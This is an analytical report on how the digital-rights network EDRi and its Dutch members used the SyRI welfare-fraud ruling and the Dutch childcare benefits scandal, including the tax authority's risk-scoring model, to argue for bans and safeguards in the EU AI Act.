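# European Digital Rights (EDRi) on AI in welfare: SyRI, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the EU AI Act

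## What was SyRI, and why did a Dutch court strike it down?

European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a Brussels-based network of organisations that campaign for privacy, free expression and other civil rights online, largely by trying to shape EU law. Its best-known Dutch member, Bits of Freedom, helped found it in June 2002. Bits of Freedom (2010) put the membership at 27 organisations. The number had passed 40 by 2019, according to the annual report of Bits of Freedom (2020). EDRi's current list, *Our Network*, has more than 50 members, including a second Dutch one, Vrijschrift, a foundation that promotes free knowledge and culture. EDRi has tried to shape the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, which bans some uses of AI and attaches duties to others.

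Two Dutch cases became examples in that campaign. In one, the childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. The other involved SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication"), a government system that linked data from several public bodies to flag people for fraud investigation. In February 2020, a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI breached the European Convention on Human Rights.

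### How the system worked

Dutch officials had been matching data for years before SyRI became law, as The Hague District Court recounted in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). In 2005 a project called Waterproof compared water companies' consumption figures with the living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. After the Dutch Data Protection Authority objected, investigators moved their file-matching into a closed environment they called the "black box", which ran until 2010. An amendment to the SUWI Act, which organises the Dutch work and benefits agencies, gave the practice a statutory basis from January 2014. Section 64 allows public bodies to pool data to combat fraud. Section 65 covered SyRI itself, along with a chapter of a decree that fills in the detail.

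To start a project, two or more bodies (including municipalities, the employee insurance agency, the tax authority and the immigration service) formed an alliance and asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to apply SyRI for a stated purpose and period. They had to specify the data, the indicators and the risk model, meaning the set of indicators, links and threshold that determined whom SyRI would flag. A national steering group advised the minister, who announced the start of each approved project in the Government Gazette.

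SyRI could use 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits, permits and civic integration duties. For health insurance, it could use only whether a person was insured. A foundation called the Benefits Intelligence Agency collected the files, replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes, and ran the coded data against the risk model. Each indicator carried points, with more points for indicators that were less likely to occur. Totals below the cut-off had no consequence. The rest were "potential hits", for which the agency turned the codes back into names and passed the data to an analysis unit at the ministry's inspectorate. Officials there looked for false positives and made the final selection.

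The real indicators and weights are secret, so this example is invented. Suppose a model gives 5 points when someone receives social assistance as a single person but healthcare allowance as part of a couple, 4 points when the tax authority knows of a bank account that the municipality does not, and 2 points for very low water use. A score of 7 or more is a potential hit. Resident A has the mismatched benefits and very low water use, and scores 5 + 2 = 7. Resident B has the unknown account and very low water use, and scores 4 + 2 = 6. If A's partner moved out last month, the allowance office has not yet updated its records, and A's water meter is broken, A still scores 7. Only a person who later reviews the case can discover the innocent explanation, while B, who may well be hiding savings, goes unnoticed.

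The numbers are made up, but the indicators are plausible. The first two resemble examples the government gave. The third comes from the State's evidence, as Vervloesem (2020) reports it in *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*, which also lists the broken meter among several harmless causes.

The minister issued a risk report for each person or company that remained after the inspectorate's check, stating that they deserved investigation. The report went to the bodies that had asked for the project, and the police and prosecutors could also request it. The minister could keep it in a register for up to two years. Nobody had to tell the person concerned. Someone who suspected a report existed could ask to see the register, but would first have needed to notice the announcement in the Gazette or live in a municipality that chose to send its residents a letter.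 An agency could not cut a benefit based on a risk report alone and had to investigate first.

SyRI was used rather little. The ministry launched five projects from 2015 onwards, including two in Rotterdam, one in Capelle aan den IJssel and one in Haarlem, and the State confirmed in court that it had applied SyRI only in so-called problem districts. Vervloesem reports that only two of the five went ahead and that, according to the newspaper *De Volkskrant*, none had uncovered new fraud. The government told the Tweede Kamer (2020), the lower house of parliament, that as far as it could trace, SyRI's risk reports had led to no investigations in Capelle. On the available evidence, few people, if any, probably lost benefits because of SyRI, and the lawsuit depended on what the law allowed the State to do to everyone else.

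### Who went to court

Five organisations and two authors served the summons on 27 March 2018. The organisations were the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists (NJCM), the civil rights group Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten, the foundation Privacy First, an umbrella organisation that defends the privacy of psychotherapy patients, and the National Client Council, which speaks for users of the benefits agencies. The authors, Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari, sued in their own names as ambassadors for the case, according to Privacy First's *State sued over risk profiling of citizens*. The trade union confederation FNV later joined on the claimants' side. The judges refused to hear the claims of the client council, because it has no legal personality, and of both authors, because neither had shown a concrete link between SyRI and their own data.

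Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, wrote to the court on 26 September 2019 in support of the claimants. Alston accepted that welfare fraud exists and deserves punishment, but objected that SyRI put whole neighbourhoods under suspicion, "the digital equivalent of fraud inspectors knocking on every door", while better-off areas escaped such scrutiny. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) quotes the same brief as warning of threats to human rights "in particular for the poorest in society". In a public statement that October, Alston said the Netherlands was building a "surveillance state for the poor". *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021) repeats the phrase at the start of its analysis of the judgment.

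Neither EDRi nor its Dutch members brought the case, and they are not among the signatories of the coalition's letter to the cabinet after its victory, in Platform Burgerrechten's *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020). Bits of Freedom did give SyRI bad publicity. It presents the annual Big Brother Awards for gross violations of privacy, and in 2019 an expert jury gave its prize to SyRI, as Bits of Freedom's *Big Brother Awards* records. The ceremony was on 29 November, a month after the court hearing and about ten weeks before the judgment. Carsten Herstel, a director-general at the ministry, accepted the prize in person and told the audience it was only logical for the government to get an alert when someone who owns a house also receives a rental allowance for it. Bits of Freedom also had a personal link to the case, since Februari sat on its advisory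 board. But its annual report for 2019 mentions the case as a subject of public debate and does not count it among the organisation's own achievements, which seems fair.

### The test under Article 8

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, home and correspondence. Its second paragraph allows a government to interfere with these if doing so is in accordance with the law and "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several listed aims, including the country's economic wellbeing. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life and that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim, but they disagreed about whether the interference was necessary.

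The Hague District Court agreed with the State that there was a general need for an instrument like SyRI. It cited uncontested estimates of 153 million euros in social security fraud and between half a billion and one billion euros in welfare fraud, and it agreed that the government should use new technology against both. The claimants argued that SyRI had caught nobody, but the court rejected this argument because it read the Strasbourg case law as not requiring a government to prove in advance that a measure works. It also declined to condemn risk profiling as such. Dutch appeal judges had already accepted linking limited sets of data to select cases for inspection, where objective criteria justified the profile.

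SyRI failed at the next step, where the court asked whether the law struck a fair balance between fighting fraud and intruding on private life. The judges drew on *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom*, a 2008 European Court of Human Rights ruling on police retention of DNA profiles, under which a state that pioneers a new technology bears a special responsibility for getting that balance right. The Netherlands did not claim to be a pioneer with SyRI, and the facts of the two cases were quite different, but the court thought the responsibility still applied because an ordinary person can hardly gauge what such a system does with their data.

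Most of the court's reasoning concerns secrecy. The legislation did not disclose which facts raise someone's risk, what kind of algorithm the model used, how the inspectorate had validated it or how officials made the final selection. The State argued that citizens would adjust their behaviour if they had this information. Vervloesem finds that defence weak because many of the indicators were already known or easy to guess, and doubts that people committing benefit fraud would waste water just to raise their recorded use. The judges focused on the consequences of the secrecy and did not need to go as far as Vervloesem. A person with a risk report against them could not work out how to contest it, and a person whose data SyRI had processed without flagging them could not check whether the processing was justified. The inspectorate's review did not solve the problem, because its method was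 also secret.

The court then considered the quantity of data. It accepted that the law's purposes were specific enough, and it rejected the claimants' description of SyRI as a random trawl because the decree set out an exhaustive list of data categories. But the court found it hard to imagine any type of personal data outside that list. No independent body reviewed a project as a whole before it began. Each participating body judged for itself whether its own files were necessary, so no one had to consider what all the files together would reveal. The steering group's advice did not bind the minister, and its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The inspectorate sat in that group, could take part in a project, and carried out the final analysis.

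A related gap was in the State's data protection impact assessment. EU law requires this written examination of risks for high-risk data processing. The State had carried out one for the legislation in general, before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applied, and argued that this was enough. The judges could not see why it had not done one for each project, since there had been only five.

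The court found that these defects together left the SyRI legislation insufficiently "transparent and verifiable" to justify the intrusion. The judges stressed that they had weighed the circumstances together, so the result is hard to apply elsewhere. It is unclear from the judgment whether secrecy alone would have been enough to strike SyRI down, or whether using less data would have saved it. The court also left room for a secret model if the law contains other safeguards to compensate, but didn't specify which ones would be enough. Maranke Wieringa, a researcher on algorithmic accountability at Utrecht University, told Vervloesem in an interview that the government could respond with a "SyRI 2.0", much the same system but less opaque, just as it had answered the objections to Waterproof by passing a law. Tijmen Wisman, who chaired Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten, thought that even with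 more openness, the State would still know far more about citizens than they know about it. Yet even Hendrickx and Wisman (2020) concede in *The SyRI Victory* that government profiling is difficult to reject outright, because so much depends on the task and the safeguards.

### What the judges left open

The judgment is more cautious about discrimination than its reputation suggests. The claimants, supported by FNV and Alston, argued that SyRI stigmatised poor neighbourhoods. They said that officials who search only in problem districts will find irregularities there, and that these findings then reinforce the districts' bad name. The Hague District Court held that using SyRI only in such districts is not disproportionate in every case. It saw a risk that the system would make connections based on bias, for instance against people of lower socio-economic status or with an immigration background,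 but could not say whether SyRI had done so. Because the court could not see the indicators, it also could not tell whether the safeguards kept the risk in check, and it counted this against the State. This is much weaker than a finding of discrimination, but it places the burden on the State, which holds the evidence and arguably should bear it.

How SyRI worked remained in dispute. DutchNews.nl (2019) described a system that builds profiles from people already caught committing fraud and then searches the records for others like them. The claimants spoke of data mining and deep learning, in which software finds patterns for itself in large amounts of data. According to the State, SyRI merely compared existing facts using a "simple decision tree" and did not predict anyone's behaviour. The State also described the system of points and a cut-off, which most people would not call a decision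 tree. The judges could not verify the State's account because it had shown them neither the model nor the indicators. Based on ministers' statements to parliament, they assumed that SyRI used no deep learning at that time, but noted that the law would have permitted it. Citing the case as a ruling against self-learning AI therefore goes beyond what the court decided.

Both sides agreed that SyRI involved profiling as the GDPR defines it. The claimants also argued that a risk report was a fully automated decision, which the GDPR generally forbids when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The court agreed that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life, even if no investigation follows. But it did not rule on whether the prohibition applied, because it had already found a breach of Article 8 and saw no need to examine the specific GDPR provisions.

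The court used the GDPR's general principles of transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation to interpret Article 8. Appelman and colleagues single out this use of the GDPR, and the weight the court placed on transparency, for critical analysis. They point out that the European Court of Human Rights had not yet considered an automated decision system run by a public authority, and the Dutch judges thought the Strasbourg rulings on mass surveillance too different to follow closely. The GDPR principles gave Article 8 some concrete content for a case of this kind. But because the court used them to interpret Article 8, its judgment does not directly establish which GDPR article a system like SyRI would break.

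### What fell and what stood

The court declared that Section 65 of the SUWI Act and the accompanying chapter of the decree had no binding effect. This formally applied only to the four remaining claimants and the people they represent, but Privacy First represents all citizens of the Netherlands, so the limitation had little practical effect. Section 64 remained in force, so public bodies could still pool data to fight fraud, but without using SyRI.

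The claimants lost nearly everything else they had asked for. They wanted the risk models for two projects, including Capelle, but the judges referred them to the administrative courts and said the State did not have to hand over the models just because the legislation was unlawful. The models therefore stayed secret, an odd result for a case decided on secrecy. The court found the demand that the State destroy all the data it had collected too general. It also rejected a complaint that the tax authority had breached its duty of confidentiality, partly because the claimants had not substantiated it. It did not examine the claim for an outright ban on processing, which concerned only the two authors it had already turned away. The UN announced that day, in a press release that Scoop reposted as *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020), that the court had ordered an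 immediate halt to SyRI. Strictly speaking, the court had removed SyRI's legal basis, which had the same practical effect.

By then, Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI, in 2019, under pressure from the lawsuit, according to Privacy First. On 23 April 2020 State Secretary Tamara van Ark told the Tweede Kamer (2020) that no projects were running, that no new requests had come in for some time and that the ministry would not handle any that did. The government would not appeal. One reason she gave was that SyRI had not proved efficient or effective against fraud, which the judges had treated as irrelevant. The judgment therefore became final without a higher court having reviewed its reasoning. Within a week the government sent parliament a new bill on data-sharing between public bodies. In protest, the coalition pointed to the childcare benefits affair,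 in which opaque data analysis had already harmed thousands of innocent people.

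## What went wrong in the childcare benefits scandal, and how much was the algorithm's doing?

In the childcare benefits scandal (the *toeslagenaffaire*), the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of fraud between about 2005 and 2019 and ordered them to repay money they had already spent on childcare. An early count put the number of accused parents at about 26,000. The tax authority's benefits division used its own algorithm to score applications for childcare benefit. This algorithm was separate from SyRI, which came under the Ministry of Social Affairs, while the tax authority belongs to the Ministry of Finance.

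### From advance payments to debt

Childcare benefit refunds part of the cost of registered childcare to parents who work or study. The share depends mainly on income and runs from 33.3% for high earners to 96% for poor families, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which focuses on the algorithm. The tax authority pays in advance, often before anyone has checked the application, then works out the final amount after the year ends and reclaims any excess. Paying in advance was a political choice that made the benefit quick to obtain but easy to abuse.

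From 2011 politicians pushed for a tougher line on fraud. The pressure grew in 2013, when it emerged that a gang had brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and kept most of the money. That year the tax authority set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), a team that looked for organisers of fraud and often treated childminding agencies as suspects. The tax authority also began using its algorithm, the risk classification model, that year.

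The best-known CAF case concerned an agency in Eindhoven called Dadim. A judge had found no fraud there in 2012, and officials who visited sixteen of its childminders in November 2013 found no evidence of it either. In April 2014 the tax authority nevertheless classified 317 of the agency's clients as fraudsters. Almost all of them had dual citizenship. In many such cases the CAF team assumed, without any supporting figures, that 80% of the parents were guilty.

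For other parents, a missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of their own share of the costs, was enough for the tax authority to reclaim everything and stop future payments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. According to Amnesty International, the tax authority also had a financial incentive to reclaim as much as possible, whether or not the accusation was correct, because it had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself. Some families lost their homes, and others broke up under the strain.

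The National Ombudsman criticised the "disproportionately harsh" treatment of 232 families in the Eindhoven case in August 2017, but the scandal became widely known only when RTL Nieuws and *Trouw* reported on it in September 2018. In October 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, abandoned its earlier case law and held that the tax authority could take proportionality into account. A parliamentary committee then questioned ministers and officials, and concluded in its report of 17 December 2020, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), that the affair had violated basic principles of the rule of law. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before an election. It also admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality.

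### Counting and compensating the victims

The count of 26,000 soon looked too low, as 42,000 parents had come forward by June 2021. In February 2026 the government told the Dutch parliament that it had assessed all registrations, more than 69,000, by the end of 2025. Every parent it recognised as a victim received at least 30,000 euros, and the average after a full assessment was 40,400 euros. In March 2026 the government expected the whole recovery operation to cost no more than 11.6 billion euros.

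A registration is only a request for recognition as a victim, and even recognition has become an unreliable measure of who was wronged. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper *NRC* that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, as Hart van Nederland reported in *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the errors delayed help for real victims. The ministry will not reclaim the money. If these sources are right, the compensation figures greatly overstate how many parents the tax authority wronged.

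Some victims are still waiting to be compensated for their further losses. One foundation that handles these claims settles about 300 a month and needs to settle at least 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Sandra Palmen, the minister now trying to speed up the settlements, was the tax authority lawyer who warned her superiors in 2017 that they were acting unlawfully. The State's liability may also grow. In a judgment published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the State liable for harm to the children of one victim. Three members of parliament questioned the government about the ruling in van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

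### What the risk classification model did

The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined the model in its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Tax authority staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications, producing a scorecard that assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the number of children and the distance between the family's home and the childcare. The more closely a new application resembled the incorrect examples, the higher its risk score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tax authority regularly retrained the model on new examples, which added some indicators and removed others.

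Every month the model scored all applications, and officials manually checked the 100 with the highest scores. The tax authority also described the rule slightly differently, saying that officials checked every application scoring above 0.8, topped up with the highest-scoring ones below that. Applications with low scores went through automatically.

A high score could hold up payment, and officials would usually ask the parent for documents. If they were satisfied, they released the money with any arrears. The head of the benefits division told the regulator that the aim was to catch errors early, so that parents would not face a large repayment after the end of the year. But the official reviewing a case could not see which indicators had produced the score, and had to find out for themselves why the application was suspect. Amnesty International adds that the official could then label the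 parent a fraudster, however minor the error.

One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The tax authority said it had used this since 2013, though surviving records confirm it only from March 2016 to October 2018. Not being Dutch raised the score, but could not by itself produce a high score. The published extract from the May 2018 scorecard gives 8 points for one value of the nationality field and minus 1 for the other, but leaves out the weights of the other indicators, so it is hard to know how much nationality mattered. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it treated a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch.

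The finance minister said staff had included the indicator because of what earlier checks had found. This is a weak basis if those checks had concentrated on foreigners, because a model trained on their results can reflect where officials used to look as well as where the errors are. In October 2018 the tax authority removed the indicator because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. The authority attributed this to better public information and an improved application form, and did not say that the indicator had been discriminatory.

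### The regulator's findings and fines

Nationality is relevant to childcare benefit because a foreign applicant must live in the Netherlands lawfully. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, objected that the model's indicator did not distinguish foreigners who were entitled to the benefit from those who were not. A better indicator would have shown whether someone was Dutch, an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality, or a citizen of another country with a valid residence permit. Since this alternative was available, the regulator found the cruder indicator unnecessary, and therefore unlawful, as well as discriminatory.

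It reached the same two conclusions about what officials did without the model. From July 2013 they requested monthly overviews of applications by nationality to spot unusual activity in particular groups. They also looked up the nationalities of people connected to a fraud tip, because they thought a shared nationality suggested organised abuse. Between May 2018 and February 2019 alone they ran 213 such searches. In 2014 a tip about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals led them to pull data on all 6,074 Ghanaian applicants, including people who were also Dutch. They did the same with 363 Bulgarians.

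Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), dated 25 November, fined the finance minister 2.75 million euros: 1 million for the model's nationality indicator, 1 million for using nationality in the search for organised fraud, and 750,000 for keeping the second nationalities of Dutch citizens on file until June 2020 without needing them. The minister accepted the findings. The regulator also held it against the tax authority that its director-general had falsely answered in July 2017 that it neither held data on dual nationality nor used nationality to select parents for checks. The tax authority corrected this only in April 2019.

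A larger fine of 3.7 million euros followed on 12 April 2022, according to the law firm Holla's *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023). The fine was for the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), a register in which the tax authority had for years kept unlawful and sometimes incorrect reports of suspected fraud. The register held information on more than 244,000 people. Staff consulted it when assessing tax returns and benefit applications and when building risk models, so human suspicion and automated scoring were not cleanly separated.

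### How small errors became large debts

Parents could come under scrutiny because the model gave them a high score or because officials were investigating their childminding agency or nationality. However they were selected, parents who had made a small mistake had to repay a whole year's benefit because the tax authority read the law as entitling them to nothing unless they had met every condition. The courts upheld this reading until October 2019, and the law had no hardship clause that would have allowed exceptions.

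A hypothetical family with childcare costs of 15,000 euros a year and an income low enough for the 96% rate would receive 14,400 euros and have to pay the other 600 itself. If it paid only 300, officials applying a proportionate rule would deduct the missing 300 euros from the recognised costs and reclaim 96% of that, or 288 euros. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they would reclaim the full 14,400 euros, fifty times as much. A high-income family with the same costs and shortfall would have received 33.3% and would have to repay about 5,000 euros, so the largest demands fell on the poorest families, who were least able to pay.

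The rule also magnified the effect of biased selection. Suppose officials check 1% of Dutch applicants and 2% of foreign applicants, and one family in each group has made the mistake just described. With proportionate repayment, the expected loss is 2.88 euros for the Dutch family and 5.76 euros for the foreign one. With full repayment, the expected losses are 144 and 288 euros. The selection is discriminatory in both cases, but full repayment raises the foreign family's extra expected loss from 2.88 to 144 euros. The effect is the same when officials single out a nationality by hand.

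Debt collection then made things worse. If the tax authority had labelled a parent a fraudster, and the parent had received more than 10,000 euros in a year or owed more than 3,000, it assumed intent or gross negligence by default. These parents could not repay in instalments. A 300-euro shortfall would put the low-income family in the example over both limits, and if an official labelled the family fraudulent, it would have to repay 14,400 euros at once.

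### How far was the algorithm to blame?

Amnesty International mainly blames discriminatory design. It argues that the tax authority treated foreign nationality as a sign of likely fraud, that this amounted to racial profiling, and that a self-learning "black box" system kept officials and parents from noticing or challenging it. Amnesty calls for a ban on using nationality data in this kind of risk scoring, a ban on self-learning algorithms in public decisions with major effects, and binding human rights assessments. The government replied that checking whether someone is Dutch is different from using nationality as a risk factor. That defence is weak because applicants scored worse for not being Dutch.

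The charge of racial profiling is harder to support against the model than against the tax authority as a whole. The model's nationality indicator treated a German parent as foreign and a parent with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality as Dutch, so it tracked ethnicity only loosely. Other indicators may have tracked ethnicity more closely, but the weights are not public. The case is much stronger for the manual searches, in which officials singled out Ghanaians and Bulgarians, whether or not they also held a Dutch passport. Some officials called Caribbean families an "Antillean nest".

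The model probably accounts for only a minority of the victims. If officials checked 100 of its selections every month from the start of 2013 to the end of 2019, they checked 8,400 applications. Even if each application had come from a different innocent family, and all those families had been ruined, they would make up about a third of the early count of 26,000 victims. This estimate is rough, because the monthly number may have been higher at times and nobody knows the true number of victims. But many selected parents presumably sent in their documents and got their money, so the real share is probably well below a third. The Eindhoven parents were harmed through a group investigation, and because most had dual citizenship, the model's nationality indicator would generally have counted them as Dutch anyway.

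Amnesty International's report calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal and says that not all the harm came from the discrimination it describes.

*Hollow rights victories?* argues that the scandal was rooted in politics and law, so fixing algorithms alone would not prevent a repeat. The official inquiries mostly support this view. The Ombudsman condemned the harshness of the enforcement. An advisory committee under the former minister Piet Hein Donner found that the benefits division had deliberately sought the limits of enforcement and overstepped them. The parliamentary committee described policies that left officials little or no room to consider a family's circumstances. The data protection regulator found that the model discriminated, but it investigated only the use of nationality, and it imposed an equally heavy fine for the manual searches. None of these inquiries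 established how many parents lost their benefits because of the model.

The model was still harmful. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that its unnecessary use of nationality exposed applicants to a higher risk of being wrongly labelled as fraudsters. The secrecy of the score probably added to that risk, since an official who doesn't know why a file is suspect may seize on any defect, and under the all-or-nothing rule any defect was enough to demand full repayment. A fairer law would have reduced the damage, but foreign parents would still have faced more checks and more delayed payments. However, the order of events supports the political and legal explanation. The tax authority took nationality out of the model in October 2018, but parents could still have to repay everything for small mistakes until the Council of State changed its position a year later.

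## How did EDRi and its Dutch members use the two cases?

EDRi cited SyRI far more than the childcare benefits scandal. It named SyRI as an example of harmful AI in welfare in three of its main AI papers from 2020 and 2021, while the scandal appears only in a guest article that Bits of Freedom wrote for EDRi's newsletter. In the Netherlands, Bits of Freedom later used both cases, and by 2026 it wanted the government to stop using profiling algorithms altogether.

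### Red lines and a "famous case"

The European Commission published a White Paper on regulating AI on 19 February 2020, two weeks after the SyRI judgment. It proposed to separate high-risk from low-risk AI and concentrate new safeguards on the high-risk uses. EDRi replied on 4 June with *Recommendations for a Fundamental Rights-based Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, in which Chander (2020), an EDRi policy adviser, argued that safeguards were not enough unless the law first banned some uses completely. Twenty-eight organisations took part in the consultation behind EDRi's paper, and Bits of Freedom and Vrijschrift were among those that helped most.

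EDRi proposed seven of these "red lines", including predictive policing, general-purpose scoring of citizens, and letting AI "solely determine" who receives essential public services such as social security. Any other AI system would need a public human rights impact assessment. EDRi also wanted evidence that each system served its purpose, public statistics on where AI was in use and who had built it, and a way for individuals and groups to complain to bodies such as an ombudsman. It rejected the assumption that governments should promote AI in the public sector by default. It wanted the law to define AI narrowly and exclude "mundane and simplistic applications".

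Chander did not mention SyRI, but EDRi did in *Artificial Intelligence & Fundamental Rights*, a short explainer that encouraged other rights groups to respond to the same consultation. In the passage on welfare, EDRi called SyRI the "famous case" and discussed it before Poland's profiling of unemployed people. It accurately reported discrimination as something the court thought could happen, but dated the ruling to 2019, when the hearing took place, instead of February 2020. A bigger problem is that EDRi wrote in the explainer that AI today typically means machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data. The State denied that SyRI did this, and the judges could not check whether it did.

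On 12 January 2021 EDRi and 61 other organisations wrote to the Commission, which was about to propose the AI Act. EDRi's *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021) uses SyRI to illustrate how automated systems harm poor, migrant and working-class people. Bits of Freedom signed, as did NJCM, one of the claimants in the SyRI case. The signatories wanted to ban biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing outright, but for welfare they asked the EU to "legally restrict" AI that "unduly" infringes on access to benefits, a softer demand than in June. This wording fits SyRI better, because a system can restrict access to benefits without making the decision alone. But it doesn't explain what "unduly" means, which the Dutch court had to work out under Article 8.

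### The draft ban on social scoring

The Commission's April 2021 proposal would have banned public authorities from scoring people's "trustworthiness" over a period of time if the score led to certain kinds of bad treatment. In its *European Commission adoption consultation* (3 August 2021), EDRi warned that this ban would probably miss "the notorious Dutch SyRI case". The draft seemed to target a single general-purpose score, whereas SyRI scored people only to find fraud. EDRi asked the EU to replace "trustworthiness" with "risk", drop the time period and the idea of a single score, and extend the ban to companies.

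The tax authority's model would have illustrated this gap better than SyRI. EDRi acknowledged that the draft could still cover a special-purpose score if an authority used data from one context in another, or if the effects were unjustified or disproportionate. SyRI was designed to combine data from different contexts, including debts and education, while officials used the tax authority's model to score childcare benefit applications in order to check those same applications.

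### Where the benefits scandal appears

Bits of Freedom wrote about the scandal on 10 February 2021, less than a month after the Dutch cabinet resigned. In EDRi's *We want more than "symbolic" gestures in response to discriminatory algorithms* (2021), it described families who asked why the tax authority had accused them and received page after page of blacked-out text. It said the authority had used self-learning algorithms, but that choosing discriminatory identifiers was "a human call". It therefore demanded accountability from the people in charge as well as a ban on discriminatory algorithms, and joined EDRi's call for red lines in the AI Act. It warned that several municipalities were still using algorithms to investigate social assistance fraud.

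This account is fairly consistent with the later findings, because it blames policy as well as software. But it blurs the distinction between officials' investigations and the risk classification model. Bits of Freedom wrote that the tax authority had used dual nationality as a marker for fraud. Officials did so in some investigations, but the model treated people with dual nationality as Dutch.

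EDRi did not take up the example in its submission that August. EDRi and Bits of Freedom then drafted a joint statement with eight other organisations, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), which was published on 30 November and signed by more than 110 groups. The signatories wanted the social scoring ban to cover "harmful social profiling practices currently used in the European context", but named neither Dutch case. Announcing the statement in *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021), EDRi wrote that fraud detection systems were wrongly targeting "poor, working-class and migrant areas". That sounds like SyRI, which the government used only in certain districts.

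Amnesty International had chosen the opposite emphasis a month earlier, using the scandal as its leading example in *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, also cited the scandal to argue for publishing impact assessments and banning the use of profiling to predict fraud, according to *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe*, a POLITICO article from March 2022.

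EDRi never explained why it preferred SyRI. Timing accounts for the choice in the June 2020 papers, which came out before the parliamentary inquiry, but not in the 2021 papers. A judgment against a national law was probably more useful to a network lobbying for an EU law, and it was easier to summarise. But SyRI had few known victims, perhaps none, while the scandal had ruined thousands of families. EDRi left out its best evidence that welfare enforcement can do serious harm, though using it would have meant explaining how much of that harm the algorithm caused.

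### From the AI Act to a call to stop

Bits of Freedom (2023) continued the argument in the Netherlands by asking the data protection regulator's new algorithms department to pay particular attention to profiling. It argued that data from biased policing carries the bias into software, where people are less likely to notice it.

After the EU adopted the AI Act, the regulator asked for views on the Act's ban on social scoring. Amnesty International Nederland, Bits of Freedom and NJCM answered in *Reactie Amnesty International Nederland, Bits of Freedom* (2025) that the ban should cover automated risk profiling, and they used both Dutch cases. They reasoned that a risk profile is a social score because it estimates how likely someone is to break a rule, which makes it a judgment of that person's reliability. They pointed to SyRI as an example of agencies pooling data that people had supplied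 for other purposes. They also cited the indicator "single mother" from the tax authority's model, which they classed as social behaviour. That classification is a stretch, but their argument does not depend on it because the ban also covers personal characteristics.

This reading is hard to reconcile with EDRi's position in 2021, when it feared that the word "trustworthiness" in the draft ban would exclude systems that merely score risk. The final ban no longer contains that word, and campaigners often call a draft too narrow and then read the final law broadly. Still, a ministry could quote EDRi's earlier analysis to defend its risk model. *Reactie Amnesty International Nederland en Bits of Freedom* (2025), a second response to the regulator, makes a similar argument about risk profiling in crime control and the AI Act's ban on certain predictions of crime.

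In June 2026, Benaissa and Dallinga (2026) made a simpler demand in an article for Bits of Freedom, *De overheid moet stoppen met profileringsalgoritmen* ("The government must stop using profiling algorithms"). Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom repeated the call on 31 July in *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026), a letter to the regulator's new chair. They wrote that public bodies knew their legal duties and refused to change, so the time for raising awareness was over and the regulator should concentrate on enforcement.

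### How well the cases support the demands

EDRi used SyRI to argue for bans and legal limits. It presented impact assessments, a register, notice and complaints as general rules for AI, without tying them to either Dutch case. But the cases mostly support these safeguards better than they support the bans.

| Demand | Support from SyRI | Support from the benefits scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI that alone decides access to services | None: officials reviewed the results and had to investigate | Very little: officials checked the high scores |
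| Ban on risk profiling in welfare | Limited: the court accepted profiling in principle | Partial: the model discriminated, but so did officials |
| Published impact assessment | Strong | Strong on nationality, weaker on repayments |
| Public register of uses | Limited: the Government Gazette already announced projects | Moderate: parents could not see how the model worked |
| Notice to those affected | Strong | Strong on the need for reasons |
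| Right to complain | Moderate | Moderate: parents could appeal, but the courts upheld the harsh rule |

The red line of June 2020 would not have stopped SyRI, because a risk report could lead only to an investigation. It also would not have protected the parents whom the tax authority's model selected. That model acted without an official only when it approved low-scoring applications, so the ban, read literally, would have outlawed automatic approvals and left the checks in place. EDRi dropped "solely" from its later demands on welfare. In August 2021 it wrote "solely or in part" when it asked for stricter rules on systems that analyse people's faces or bodies to control access to services such as benefits.

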